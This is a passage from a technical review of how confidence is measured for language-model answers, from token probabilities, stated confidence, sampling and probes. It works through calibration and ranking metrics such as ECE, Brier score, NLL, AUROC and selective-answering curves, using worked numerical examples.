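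In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted such a probe on answers to about 10,000 TriviaQA questions. They read the hidden state just before the model's answer and chose the layer using separate TriviaQA questions. Once fitted, a probe adds almost no computation, but it requires access to the model's internals. It also has its own familiar distribution, the questions used to fit it.

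### Eight numbers for one answer

| Source | Access needed | Cost per question | Confidence in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, renormalised | Token probabilities | One pass | 0.60 |
| Full text, total, renormalised | Token probabilities for supplied text | One pass per option | 0.71 |
| Full text, length-normalised, renormalised | Token probabilities for supplied text | One pass per option | 0.31 |
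| Probability of "true", renormalised | Token probabilities | One extra pass | 0.90 |
| Stated for the answer | Text | A few extra tokens | 0.95 |
| Stated for every option, renormalised | Text | A few more tokens | 0.64 |
| Agreement among ten answers, grouped by meaning | Text | Ten answers | 0.70 |
| Linear probe | Hidden states, plus marked answers for fitting | Almost nothing after fitting | 0.75 |

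A system that acts without a human check whenever confidence exceeds 0.8 would act on this answer under two of these eight methods. A single question cannot show which method is best calibrated.

### Why the final answer token misleads after reasoning

Option likelihoods lose most of their value if the model writes out its reasoning first. Once the text contains "therefore the answer should be C", the answer token is almost certain to be "C", whether or not C is right, so its probability measures how well the answer fits the reasoning. Michael and colleagues had planned to compare token probabilities with stated confidence, but recognised that their design had this problem because their prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning.

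The probability of an answer a to a question x is an average over all the reasoning r that the model might write:

P(a | x) = sum over r of P(r | x) × P(a | x, r)

Suppose a model's reasoning concludes A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and the model then writes the matching letter with probability 0.99. The final-token confidence in any single run is 0.99, but the probability of A averaged over runs is about 0.70, because nearly all the uncertainty lies in which reasoning the model writes. Sampling several complete answers captures this uncertainty, which the final-token probability of a single answer misses.

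The most detailed evidence comes from models that take both images and text. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, found that answer-token probabilities often ranked answers best when the models replied directly. When the models reasoned first, these probabilities ranked answers less well, even where accuracy improved, while agreement among ten samples stayed reliable. In one example, a model measured a 2-inch object as 3 inches, and its confidence in 3 rose as its reasoning settled on that figure. On average, confidence was lower when the reasoning was longer, so length alone does not explain the inflated confidence.

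Work on text-only models supports the same conclusion. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports a low correlation between accuracy and the model's confidence in its final answer tokens. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) computes confidence from the reasoning and excludes those tokens.

### How the sources compare

Early studies disagreed about which source was best. Katherine Tian and colleagues reported in 2023 that stated numbers were better calibrated than the model's conditional probabilities, and Xiong and colleagues reported in 2024 that agreement among sampled answers worked better than stated numbers. Kim and Kang show that these results can depend on the text placed before the answer when measuring its probability. They collected answers from five models on four datasets, using a prompt that asked for a guess and a probability. They computed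 the length-normalised probability of each answer twice, once after that prompt and once after the question alone.

| Source | Mean confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.732 | 0.757 |
| Stated confidence | Not affected by the choice | 0.702 |

AUROC is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Stated confidence has a higher AUROC than the first of the two token scores and a lower one than the second, although all three rate the same answers. The choice of token score mattered less when models saw options and replied with a letter, as on most common-sense benchmarks. In that format, it never changed whether stated confidence or token probability had the better AUROC. Kim and Kang recommend reading token probabilities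 after the prompt that will be used in practice and publishing that prompt in full.

Stated confidence from small models is often nearly useless. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time under a minimal prompt, while probes reach AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on the same questions. Li and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.594 and an ECE of 26.5% for Llama-3-8B's stated confidence, averaged over TriviaQA and CommonsenseQA.

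Larger models' scores for stated confidence vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private four-option questions and measured their stated confidence with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness. Lower is better, and guessing at random with confidence 0.25 scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so these differences are not purely differences in calibration.

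Asking a model to rate something other than its confidence may better predict whether its answer is correct. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 models rate their answers on seven scales, including effort and ability, across 38 tasks. The best scale's AUROC was on average 7 to 10 percentage points above that of stated confidence. Choosing the best of seven scales after seeing the results exaggerates the gain somewhat, but effort and ability ranked first often enough to suggest that some of it is real. An effort rating such as 3 out of 10 must be converted to a probability, using a mapping fitted to data, before anyone can test its calibration.

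For multiple-choice questions answered without reasoning, renormalising the probabilities of the answer letters is a sensible baseline that takes little compute. When the model reasons first, agreement among sampled answers is the safer choice if the budget allows several answers per question.

### Probes on datasets they were not fitted to

Probes look excellent on questions like those used to fit them. For the reasoning model Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, Xi and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.015 for their probe and 0.178 for stated confidence. The probe had the advantage of fitting to marked answers, which the stated numbers did not. Even so, it kept its lead on three other sets of factual questions, with ECEs between 0.014 and 0.078 against 0.436 to 0.661 for stated confidence. (They also went on to train the model to write out the probe's number.)

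Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, reached a much less favourable result after training more than 2,000 probes. They kept the amount of training data fixed while making it less and less like the test data. Their measure is the prediction-rejection ratio, which is 1 when confidence ranks answers perfectly and 0 when it ranks them at random. These results are for a simple probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three datasets with short answers:

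| Data used to fit the probe | Probe | Total probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The test dataset's own training questions | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Several other datasets, from the same and different tasks | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.57 |

The total probability needs no fitting, so it stays the same throughout. It beat this probe in every shifted setting. Among the methods tested on short answers, only one, a hybrid of a probe and answer probability, beat it under shift, and only in the mildest case.

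The two studies are compatible because they tested different things. Xi and colleagues tested transfer between sets of short factual questions, compared the probe with stated confidence, and measured calibration. Stacey and colleagues included changes of task, used a stronger baseline, and measured ranking. When Xi and colleagues tried their trivia probe on competition mathematics, its ranking carried over but its probabilities were no longer calibrated. *No Answer Needed* (2025) reports a similar limit. Its probes, which read only the question and were fitted to TriviaQA, transferred to every other dataset tested except the school mathematics set GSM8K.

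One explanation is that hidden states still carry information about correctness on new tasks, but in a different form. Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes worked on each dataset when fitted to it. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes fitted to different tasks have little in common, and that combinations of probes did not transfer reliably either.

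More complex probes have had mixed success. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026), small non-linear probes fitted to TriviaQA beat conventional ones in five of six shifted settings, but *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* reports that linear probes did best. In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) tested more than ten methods on 347,496 pieces of written reasoning and found that added complexity did not reliably help. The best AUROC (0.672) and the best ECE (0.148) came from different methods. Anyone applying a trivia-fitted probe to everyday questions should therefore also report the plain answer probability.

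### Rounded numbers and sensitive prompts

Models asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 mostly use a few numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models and found that each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. This clustering leaves most confidence bins empty, so a single common number can determine the whole expected calibration error (ECE).

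Asking for confidence on a scale from 0 to 20 separated right from wrong answers slightly better than a scale from 0 to 100 for every model tested. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 did not make the models spread out their numbers. Reasoning models may round less. On a life-expectancy task, Michael and colleagues found that 61% of reasoning models' confidence numbers were multiples of five, compared with 91% for other chat models.

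Prompt wording also affects the confidence number. When Xu and colleagues told models to answer as an expert or as a layman, the models stated higher confidence as the expert, although their accuracy hardly changed. Kim and Kang supplied correct trivia answers in two accepted spellings, and the standard spelling received 0.114 more confidence on average.

Adding answer options to a question changes both the task and the model's confidence. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) tested GPT-4o on the factual questions of SimpleQA with and without four options. The options raised accuracy from 35% to 73% and lowered ECE from 0.450 to 0.037. On the easier TriviaQA, they raised ECE slightly, from 0.071 to 0.083. Good calibration on a multiple-choice benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the same model's free-text answers are well calibrated.

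### Refusals and unusable replies

Some replies contain no usable confidence number. The model may refuse, ignore the requested format, reach its length limit, or write "moderately confident" instead of a figure. In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026), only 574 of 1,368 replies were usable. Michael and colleagues kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which cut one set of law-school logic problems from 230 to 86. This compares all the models on the same questions, but the remaining questions may be unusually easy to answer in the right format.

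Dropping unusable replies can bias the result in either direction. Suppose 80 of 100 replies are usable, with mean confidence 0.85 and 60 right answers, so the model looks overconfident by 10 percentage points. The experimenter then repeats the other 20 questions in a stricter format and gets 8 right answers. Overconfidence on the full set is 16 points if mean confidence on those 20 is 0.80, but 8 points if it is 0.40.

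ffrench-Constant and colleagues keep refusals and unparseable replies in the test by assigning each a random answer with confidence 0.25. This stops a model from improving its score by refusing hard questions that would otherwise be dropped. But such a reply has an expected Brier score of 0.1875, and five of their models did worse than that overall. For those models, refusing would have scored better than a typical answer.

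Asking a model to report a confidence of 0 when it abstains does not work well. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) reports that 14 models followed this instruction in 7% to 80% of cases, with a median of 36%. Some gave 0.95 or more, which may reflect confidence in the decision to abstain. Such a score does not measure confidence in an answer, so it should be excluded from the ECE.

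Missing confidence values are a bigger problem under distribution shift, because the share of replies with a usable value can change with the questions. For Qwen3-14B, Xi and colleagues could extract a stated confidence from 98% of replies on TriviaQA but only 72% on NQ-open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. Experimenters should report this share for every test set and decide how to handle refusals before seeing any results. They can prevent much of the problem by using a response format that forces a valid number. If values are still missing, they can repeat the analysis with high and low assumed values to check whether the missing ones could reverse the conclusion.

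## Computing the calibration and ranking metrics

Once every answer has a confidence number and a mark for right or wrong, each metric takes only a few lines of code. The results are easy to misread, because every metric leaves something out. This invented set of 100 answers serves as the main example:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Confidence minus share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
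| 0.95 | 50 | 42 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.00 |

Accuracy is 74/100 = 0.74, and mean confidence is (50 × 0.95 + 30 × 0.75 + 20 × 0.55)/100 = 0.81. In the formulas below, N is the number of answers, c_i is the confidence in answer i, and y_i is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if wrong.

### Gaps between confidence and accuracy

The simplest metric is the signed confidence gap:

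signed gap = (1/N) × sum over i of (c_i − y_i) = 0.81 − 0.74 = 0.07

The gap is mean confidence minus accuracy, calculated without bins, so a positive value means the model is overconfident on average. The sign convention varies, however. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) gives a binned version that subtracts confidence from accuracy, so a positive value there means underconfidence.

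The expected calibration error (ECE) takes the size of the gap in each bin before averaging:

ECE = sum over bins b of (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of answers in the bin, acc(b) is the share of them that are right, and conf(b) is their mean confidence. With ten equal bins, the three confidence levels in the example fall into different bins, so ECE = 0.5 × 0.11 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.07.

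ECE equals the signed gap here only because no bin is underconfident. If 18 of the 20 answers at 0.55 had been right instead of 11, accuracy would be 0.81. The signed gap would be 0, because underconfidence in that bin would cancel overconfidence elsewhere, but ECE would be 0.14.

Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht defined ECE for two-class problems in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, where they compared the predicted probability of one class with how often that class occurred. Guo and colleagues used the probability of whichever class the model chose, and language model researchers usually do the same.

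Naeini and colleagues also defined the maximum calibration error (MCE), the largest gap in any bin:

MCE = maximum over b of |acc(b) − conf(b)| = 0.11

Guo and colleagues recommend MCE for high-risk uses, where the worst case matters more than the average. But the worst bin may hold almost no answers. Adding one wrong answer at confidence 0.65 to the example would raise MCE from 0.11 to 0.65, while ECE would rise only from 0.070 to 0.076.

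### Opposite errors in the same bin

ECE depends on the choice of bins, even when the answers and their confidence stay the same. With ten bins, the variant with 18 right answers at 0.55 has an ECE of 0.14. With two bins split at 0.5, all 100 answers fall in the upper bin, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.81, so ECE is 0.

Even with ten bins, overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel within a bin. Suppose a model gives confidence 0.81 to 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 0.89 to another 50, of which 40 are right. Both groups fall in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.85. ECE is 0, even though each group's confidence is off by nine percentage points and the model is right more often when it is less confident. Bins of width 0.05 would give an ECE of 0.09. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*,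 point out that such cancellation makes it hard to tell whether a lower ECE reflects better calibration.

Narrower bins reduce the cancellation but hold fewer answers each, which makes the estimate noisier. One compromise is to give every bin the same number of answers. Nixon and colleagues used the same metrics with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins to rank several ways of correcting confidence. With equal-count bins, the rankings at different bin counts had an average correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.37 for equal-width bins (1 would mean identical rankings). *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) avoids bins by using a smoothed version of ECE.

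Bin edges matter when a model states round numbers. Guo and colleagues' bins include their upper edge but not their lower one, so a stated 0.9 shares a bin with 0.85. Code that includes the lower edge would put it with 0.95. A stated confidence of 0 belongs to no bin under their definition. A reported ECE should therefore come with the number of bins, their type and how edges are handled.

### Calibration of the other options

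ECE checks only the probability of the chosen option. Classwise ECE checks the probabilities of all K classes, one class at a time, and averages the results:

classwise ECE = (1/K) × sum over classes k and bins b of (n_bk / N) × |freq(b, k) − conf(b, k)|

Here n_bk is the number of questions where the probability of class k falls in bin b, conf(b, k) is the mean of those probabilities, and freq(b, k) is the share of those questions where k is the right answer.

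Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions, always with confidence 0.8. It answers "yes" 50 times and is right 45 times, and answers "no" 50 times and is right 35 times. Overall, it is right 80% of the time, so ECE is 0. But when it gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, the correct answer is "yes" 90% of the time, and when it gives "yes" a probability of 0.2, the correct answer is "yes" 30% of the time. The model underestimates the probability of "yes" and overestimates that of "no" by 0.10 in every bin, so classwise ECE is 0.10.

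The choice between ordinary and per-class ECE can change how effective a correction appears. Nixon and colleagues tested histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy seen in its bin, on an image classifier with 1,000 categories. It reduced ordinary ECE by 78% (from 0.067 to 0.015) but per-class ECE by only 19% (from 0.224 to 0.181). *Beyond temperature scaling* (2019) describes another image classifier whose top-choice confidence was nearly calibrated after correction, while its classwise probabilities remained poorly calibrated.

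Classwise ECE requires a probability for every option, which a single stated confidence does not supply. It also requires classes that keep their meaning from question to question. "Yes" and "no" keep theirs, but option A on CommonsenseQA might be "hallway" in one question and "waterfall" in the next. Classwise ECE computed over letters can therefore reveal a bias towards a letter, but not towards a kind of answer. Both versions of ECE also assume that each question has one right answer, which *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) challenges.

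### Proper scoring rules and the Brier score

The Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness, needs no bins:

Brier score = (1/N) × sum over i of (c_i − y_i)²

In the example, each right answer with confidence 0.95 adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the sum, and each wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025. The sum over all 100 answers is 18.65, and dividing by 100 gives a Brier score of 0.1865, where lower is better.

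A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a score. The rule is *proper* if stating the true probability gives the best expected score, and *strictly proper* if every other number gives a worse one. To see that the Brier score is strictly proper, suppose an answer is right with probability p and the model states c. The expected score is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²
= c² − 2pc + p
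= (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on c, and (c − p)² is 0 when c = p and positive otherwise, so the expected score is lowest when the model's confidence equals the true probability.

Replacing the square with an absolute value loses this property. The expected absolute error is p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c, which equals p + c(1 − 2p). For p = 0.74, reporting the true probability (c = 0.74) gives an expected error of 0.385, but reporting certainty (c = 1) gives 0.26. Training or selecting models by mean absolute error would therefore reward exaggerated confidence.

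Published Brier scores use different scales. The formula above scores only the confidence in the chosen answer. Another version adds up the squared errors over all the options, and *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (Ferrer and Ramos, 2024) divides that sum by the number of options. If a model gives four options probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.05, and the first is correct, the three versions give 0.160, 0.255 and 0.064.

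### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

Group the answers by stated confidence. For group g, let n_g be the number of answers, c_g the confidence and a_g the share right, and let a be the overall accuracy. Then the Brier score equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty:

- Reliability = sum over g of (n_g / N) × (c_g − a_g)²
- Resolution = sum over g of (n_g / N) × (a_g − a)²
- Uncertainty = a(1 − a)

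In the example:

- Reliability = 0.5 × 0.11² + 0.3 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0² = 0.0068
- Resolution = 0.5 × 0.10² + 0.3 × 0.04² + 0.2 × 0.19² = 0.0127
- Uncertainty = 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.1924

and 0.0068 − 0.0127 + 0.1924 = 0.1865.

Despite its name, reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels, so higher is better. More than half of the resolution here comes from the 20 answers at 0.55, which are right much less often than the rest. Relabelling the three confidence levels as 0.84, 0.70 and 0.55 would remove the reliability term and lower the Brier score to 0.1797.

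The split works well for stated confidence, which tends to repeat a few round numbers, but less well for token probabilities, which rarely repeat. Lane notes that when all the probabilities differ, each group contains a single answer, so its "share right" is 0 or 1 and reliability equals the entire score. Binning the probabilities makes the terms informative again, but they then no longer add up exactly to the Brier score.

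Ferrer and Ramos propose a substitute, *calibration loss*, that avoids this difficulty. They fit a correction to the probabilities, preferably on separate data, and measure how much it improves a proper score:

calibration loss = score before correction − score after correction

For the relabelling above, this is 0.1865 − 0.1797 = 0.0068, the same as the reliability term. That figure somewhat overstates the correction's benefit, because the correction was fitted and tested on the same 100 answers. A weak correction will also miss some of the miscalibration.

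For language models, the outcome is whether the model's own answer is right, so a more accurate model usually has a lower uncertainty term. In weather forecasting, the term is a property of the data, as Lane describes it, because a forecaster cannot change how often it rains. A low Brier score alone is therefore poor evidence that a language model is calibrated. For example, a model that is right on 97 of 100 questions and always states a confidence of 0.80 is underconfident by 17 points and has no resolution, but its Brier score is only 0.17² + 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.058, far better than the example model could achieve through any relabelling.

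### AUROC

To compute AUROC, pair every right answer with every wrong one and count how often the right answer has higher confidence, with ties counting half:

AUROC = (pairs with the right answer higher + 0.5 × tied pairs) / all pairs

The example has 74 × 26 = 1,924 pairs.

| Pairs | Count | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer has higher confidence | 42 × 18 + 21 × 9 = 945 | 945 |
| Equal confidence | 42 × 8 + 21 × 9 + 11 × 9 = 624 | 312 |
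| Wrong answer has higher confidence | 21 × 8 + 11 × 17 = 355 | 0 |

AUROC is 1,257/1,924 = 0.653. It stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". For every confidence threshold, the curve plots the share of right answers above the threshold against the share of wrong answers above it. The area under the curve equals the fraction obtained by counting pairs.

Almost a third of the pairs are ties, so the score depends heavily on how they are counted. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* prints a formula that gives ties no credit. Applied literally, it would score the example at 0.491, apparently worse than chance, and would give 0 to any model that always states the same confidence. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* gives ties half credit, so such a model gets 0.5.

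AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores. Dividing every score in the example by ten would leave the AUROC at 0.653 but make the model severely underconfident. In a simulation, Naeini and colleagues tested a classifier with an AUROC of 1.00, an accuracy of 0.99 and an ECE of 0.14. Their correction lowered the ECE to 0.00 and left the AUROC at 1.00.

AUROC measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, not how many answers are right. A model that is right one time in ten scores 1 if all its right answers have higher confidence than its wrong ones. If every answer is right, AUROC is undefined because there are no pairs of right and wrong answers to compare. If 98 of 100 answers are right, the score depends on how just two wrong answers rank against the rest.

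AUROC also pools different questions, so it can be high even if confidence depends only on how hard each question is. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, demonstrated this by simulating 100,000 questions with ten answers each. They drew each question's chance of a right answer evenly between 0 and 1 and compared several confidence scores:

| Confidence score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
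|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is actually right (1 or 0) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| The question's chance of a right answer | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 or 0 at random, with 1 more likely on easier questions | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The score based on the chance that a question gets a right answer does well on all three metrics without using the answer itself. It would help someone decide which questions to pass to a person, but not which of ten answers to the same question to trust. To test whether a method can distinguish between such answers, Xia and colleagues measure whether confidence changes when the answer's meaning changes. Most of the methods they tested on real models did poorly.

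### A model that always states 0.74

A second model could give the same 100 answers as the example model but state its overall accuracy, 0.74, as its confidence in each one.

| Metric | Example model | Always 0.74 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Signed gap | 0.07 | 0 |
| ECE | 0.07 | 0 |
| MCE | 0.11 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.1865 | 0.1924 |
| AUROC | 0.653 | 0.5 |

The example model is more useful than the constant model, even though its ECE is worse. Suppose a person has time to check 20 answers. The example model's 20 least confident answers include 9 wrong ones. The constant model gives every answer the same confidence, so the person would have to pick 20 at random, and about 5 of those would be wrong. The Brier score correctly ranks the example model higher. The constant model's reliability and resolution are both 0, so its score is just the uncertainty term, 0.1924. The example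 model's score is lower, and therefore better, because its resolution is larger than its miscalibration penalty.

In practice, training can move a model partway towards this constant. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, training the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 with a reward based on the Brier score lowered its ECE but did not improve its AUROC. The model mostly shifted among a few confidence values it used often. Judged by ECE alone, the training would have looked like a success. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports AUROC alongside ECE for this reason, and *Truth in Contrast* (2026) interprets ECE together with AUROC and the Brier score.

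Ferrer and Ramos go further and argue that calibration metrics should not be used to choose between models, because a proper score already measures how useful the probabilities are for making decisions. In their view, ECE and related metrics are only for diagnosing a fault that a developer could then fix. Their argument is convincing when the aim is to pick one model for a known job. It is less helpful for finding out whether confidence tracks correctness, because a proper score combines calibration with discrimination and accuracy. Nixon and colleagues make the related point that models trained on proper scores are often miscalibrated anyway. A calibration study needs both kinds of metric because they measure different things.

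### Negative log-likelihood

The other common proper score is negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what turned out to be true. With a probability for every option, that means the right option:

NLL = −(1/N) × sum over i of ln(probability of the right option for question i)

With only a confidence in the chosen answer, it means the probability that the answer was right or wrong:

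NLL = −(1/N) × sum over i of [y_i × ln(c_i) + (1 − y_i) × ln(1 − c_i)]

The two formulas agree on two-option questions but can differ when there are more options. Suppose a model chooses A with probability 0.6 and gives B 0.3, but B is correct. The loss is −ln(0.3) = 1.20 by the first formula and −ln(0.4) = 0.92 by the second. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, notes that NLL, like the Brier score, is strictly proper and that developers often train neural networks to minimize it.

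By the second formula, the example model's NLL is 0.584 and the constant model's is 0.573, so the constant model now looks better. Both scores are strictly proper, but that guarantees only that true probabilities get the best expected score. Two imperfect models can still come out in either order. NLL also splits into reliability, resolution and uncertainty, and the disagreement comes from the first two:

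| Score | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.0068 | 0.0127 | 0.1924 | 0.1865 |
| NLL | 0.043 | 0.032 | 0.573 | 0.584 |

The example model's resolution outweighs its miscalibration under the Brier score, but the reverse is true under NLL. Most of the NLL penalty for miscalibration comes from the model stating a confidence of 0.95 where 0.84 would be accurate. This understates the chance of being wrong by a factor of about three (0.05 instead of 0.16), and NLL depends on that ratio.

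According to Ferrer and Ramos, NLL and the Brier score both average the loss from decisions over all possible confidence thresholds, but the Brier score gives less weight to thresholds near 0 and 1. They simulated an overconfident classifier and a perfectly calibrated one tested on harder data. The two had equal NLL, but the overconfident one had the better Brier score. They recommend NLL as the default, especially for high-stakes uses that depend on probabilities close to 0 or 1.

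Lane's review warns that one answer can dominate NLL, and that a single wrong answer at confidence 1 makes it infinite. A mistake in the answer key can have the same effect. This is a serious problem for stated confidence, because models often state 100%. Experimenters can cap the confidence at a value such as 0.99, but the result then depends on the cap. Each wrong answer stated with certainty adds a loss of 4.6 with a cap of 0.99 and 6.9 with a cap of 0.999. In Dai and Wang's test, Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100% confidence and was wrong on about 14% of all questions, so raising the cap from 0.99 to 0.999 would increase its NLL by about 0.3, half the total NLL of the example model. The Brier score is the safer main score for stated confidence on public benchmarks. NLL is better suited to option probabilities, which are never exactly 0 or 1 in principle.

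Like the Brier score, NLL does not measure calibration alone, and it can worsen while accuracy improves. Guo and colleagues trained an image classifier whose test error fell from 29% to 27% late in training while its test NLL rose.

Raw values of either score are hard to interpret, so Ferrer and Ramos divide each by the score of a constant forecast of the observed frequencies. In the example, the ratio is 0.1865/0.1924 = 0.97 for the Brier score and 0.584/0.573 = 1.02 for NLL. A ratio above 1 means that the constant forecast scores better.

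### Selective answering

A system that may decline to answer, or pass a question to a person, can answer only when confidence reaches some threshold t. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes such a system by its coverage and its selective risk:

coverage = answers with confidence at least t / all answers

selective risk = wrong answers with confidence at least t / answers with confidence at least t

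| Threshold | Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50% | 8 of 50 | 16% |
| 0.75 | 80% | 17 of 80 | 21% |
| 0.55 | 100% | 26 of 100 | 26% |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. Someone who can accept an error rate of 20% would set the threshold at 0.95 and answer half the questions. This isn't possible with the constant model, because any threshold accepts all its answers or none, and answering a random half of the questions would leave the expected error rate at 26%.

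Declining more questions usually lowers the risk, but *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) notes that it does not always. For example, the earlier model with confidence levels of 0.81 and 0.89 has an error rate of 15% overall and 20% on the more confident half, so raising the threshold raises the risk, even though the model's ten-bin ECE is 0.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) reduces the curve to one number. *Does System One Transfer?* (2026) sorts the answers from most to least confident and averages the error rate over every possible cut-off:

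AURC = (1/N) × sum over k from 1 to N of risk(k)

where risk(k) is the error rate among the k most confident answers. Lower is better.

The formula does not specify how to order answers with equal confidence, and the order can change the AURC substantially. In the example, averaging over random orders within each confidence level gives 0.185. A simple sort could give 0.093 if the data file lists the right answers first at each level, or 0.348 if it lists the wrong ones first. Ties are common when a model gives only a few round numbers as confidence values, so experimenters should average over random orders or plot only the thresholds that occur.

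AURC also depends on accuracy, because a model with fewer wrong answers has a lower curve. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) therefore subtracts the area for the best possible ordering, which puts every right answer before every wrong one:

excess AURC = AURC − (1/N) × sum over j from 1 to W of j / (N − W + j)

W is the number of wrong answers. With 26 wrong answers out of 100, the best possible area is 0.038, so excess AURC is 0.147 for the example model and 0.222 for the constant one. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), a study of language models in African languages, reports excess AURC alongside ECE and AUROC.

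The curve and its area depend only on the order of the answers, so neither measures calibration. A threshold has to work on unlabelled questions. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* uses a labelled sample to choose a threshold that should keep the risk below a target with high probability while letting the model answer as many questions as possible.

### A minimum set to report

| Report | Question it answers |
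|---|---|
| Accuracy and the number of answers | How often is the model right, and how many answers is that based on? |
| Signed confidence gap | Is the model overconfident or underconfident on average, and by how much? |
| ECE, with the binning rule and a reliability diagram | How far is confidence from accuracy at each level? |
| Brier score, next to accuracy × (1 − accuracy) | Are the confidence numbers better than always stating the overall accuracy? |
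| AUROC, with ties counting half | Does confidence rank right answers above wrong ones? |

Each number needs a confidence interval. If the system can decline to answer, the study should also report the error rate at the coverage expected in use. If the model supplies a probability for every option, NLL is worth adding, as is classwise ECE when the classes mean the same thing in every question. Publishing each answer's confidence and correctness lets other researchers recompute these metrics with different bins or tie rules, but classwise ECE and NLL over all options also require the option probabilities and the answer key.

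## Telling miscalibration from sampling noise

The 100 answers that illustrated the metrics above had an ECE of 0.07. If a perfectly calibrated model gave the same 100 confidence numbers, its answers at 0.95 would each have a 95% chance of being right, and likewise at 0.75 and 0.55. Its ECE would still average 0.049, and would be 0.07 or more about one time in five. An ECE of 0.07 on 100 answers is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration.

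### Why a calibrated model scores above zero

ECE averages absolute gaps, so chance errors in different bins add up instead of cancelling. If 20 answers each have confidence 0.8 and a true 80% chance of being right, we expect 16 right answers, but 14 or 18 would be unremarkable, and either would produce a gap of 0.1.

The size of this bias follows from the expected absolute error of a proportion. In a bin of n answers, each with chance p of being right, the share right has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Its error is roughly normal unless n is small, and a normal error with standard deviation s has an average absolute size of s × √(2/π), or about 0.8s. The expected gap in the bin is therefore

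√(2p(1 − p) / (πn))

If N answers fill B bins equally, then n = N/B. If p is also similar in every bin, a calibrated model has

expected ECE ≈ √(2Bp(1 − p) / (πN))

For ten bins and p near 0.8, this gives a bias of √(3.2 / (π × 200)) = 0.071 with 200 questions. (An exact binomial calculation gives 0.070.) With 2,000 questions, the bias falls to 0.023. Halving the bias requires four times as many questions.

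Real bins differ in size and accuracy, so simulating the bias is better than relying on the formula. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) keeps each answer's confidence, marks the answer right at random with that probability, and computes the ECE. It repeats this 300 times and takes the 95th percentile of the results as a "chance floor". Two of the four question groups it examined had an ECE below their floor.

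### A large familiar set and a small shifted one

Suppose a team has 2,000 familiar questions and 200 shifted ones. The table shows the average ECE it would measure if accuracy were 0.8 on both sets and the model were overconfident by the same amount in each of ten bins with equal numbers of questions.

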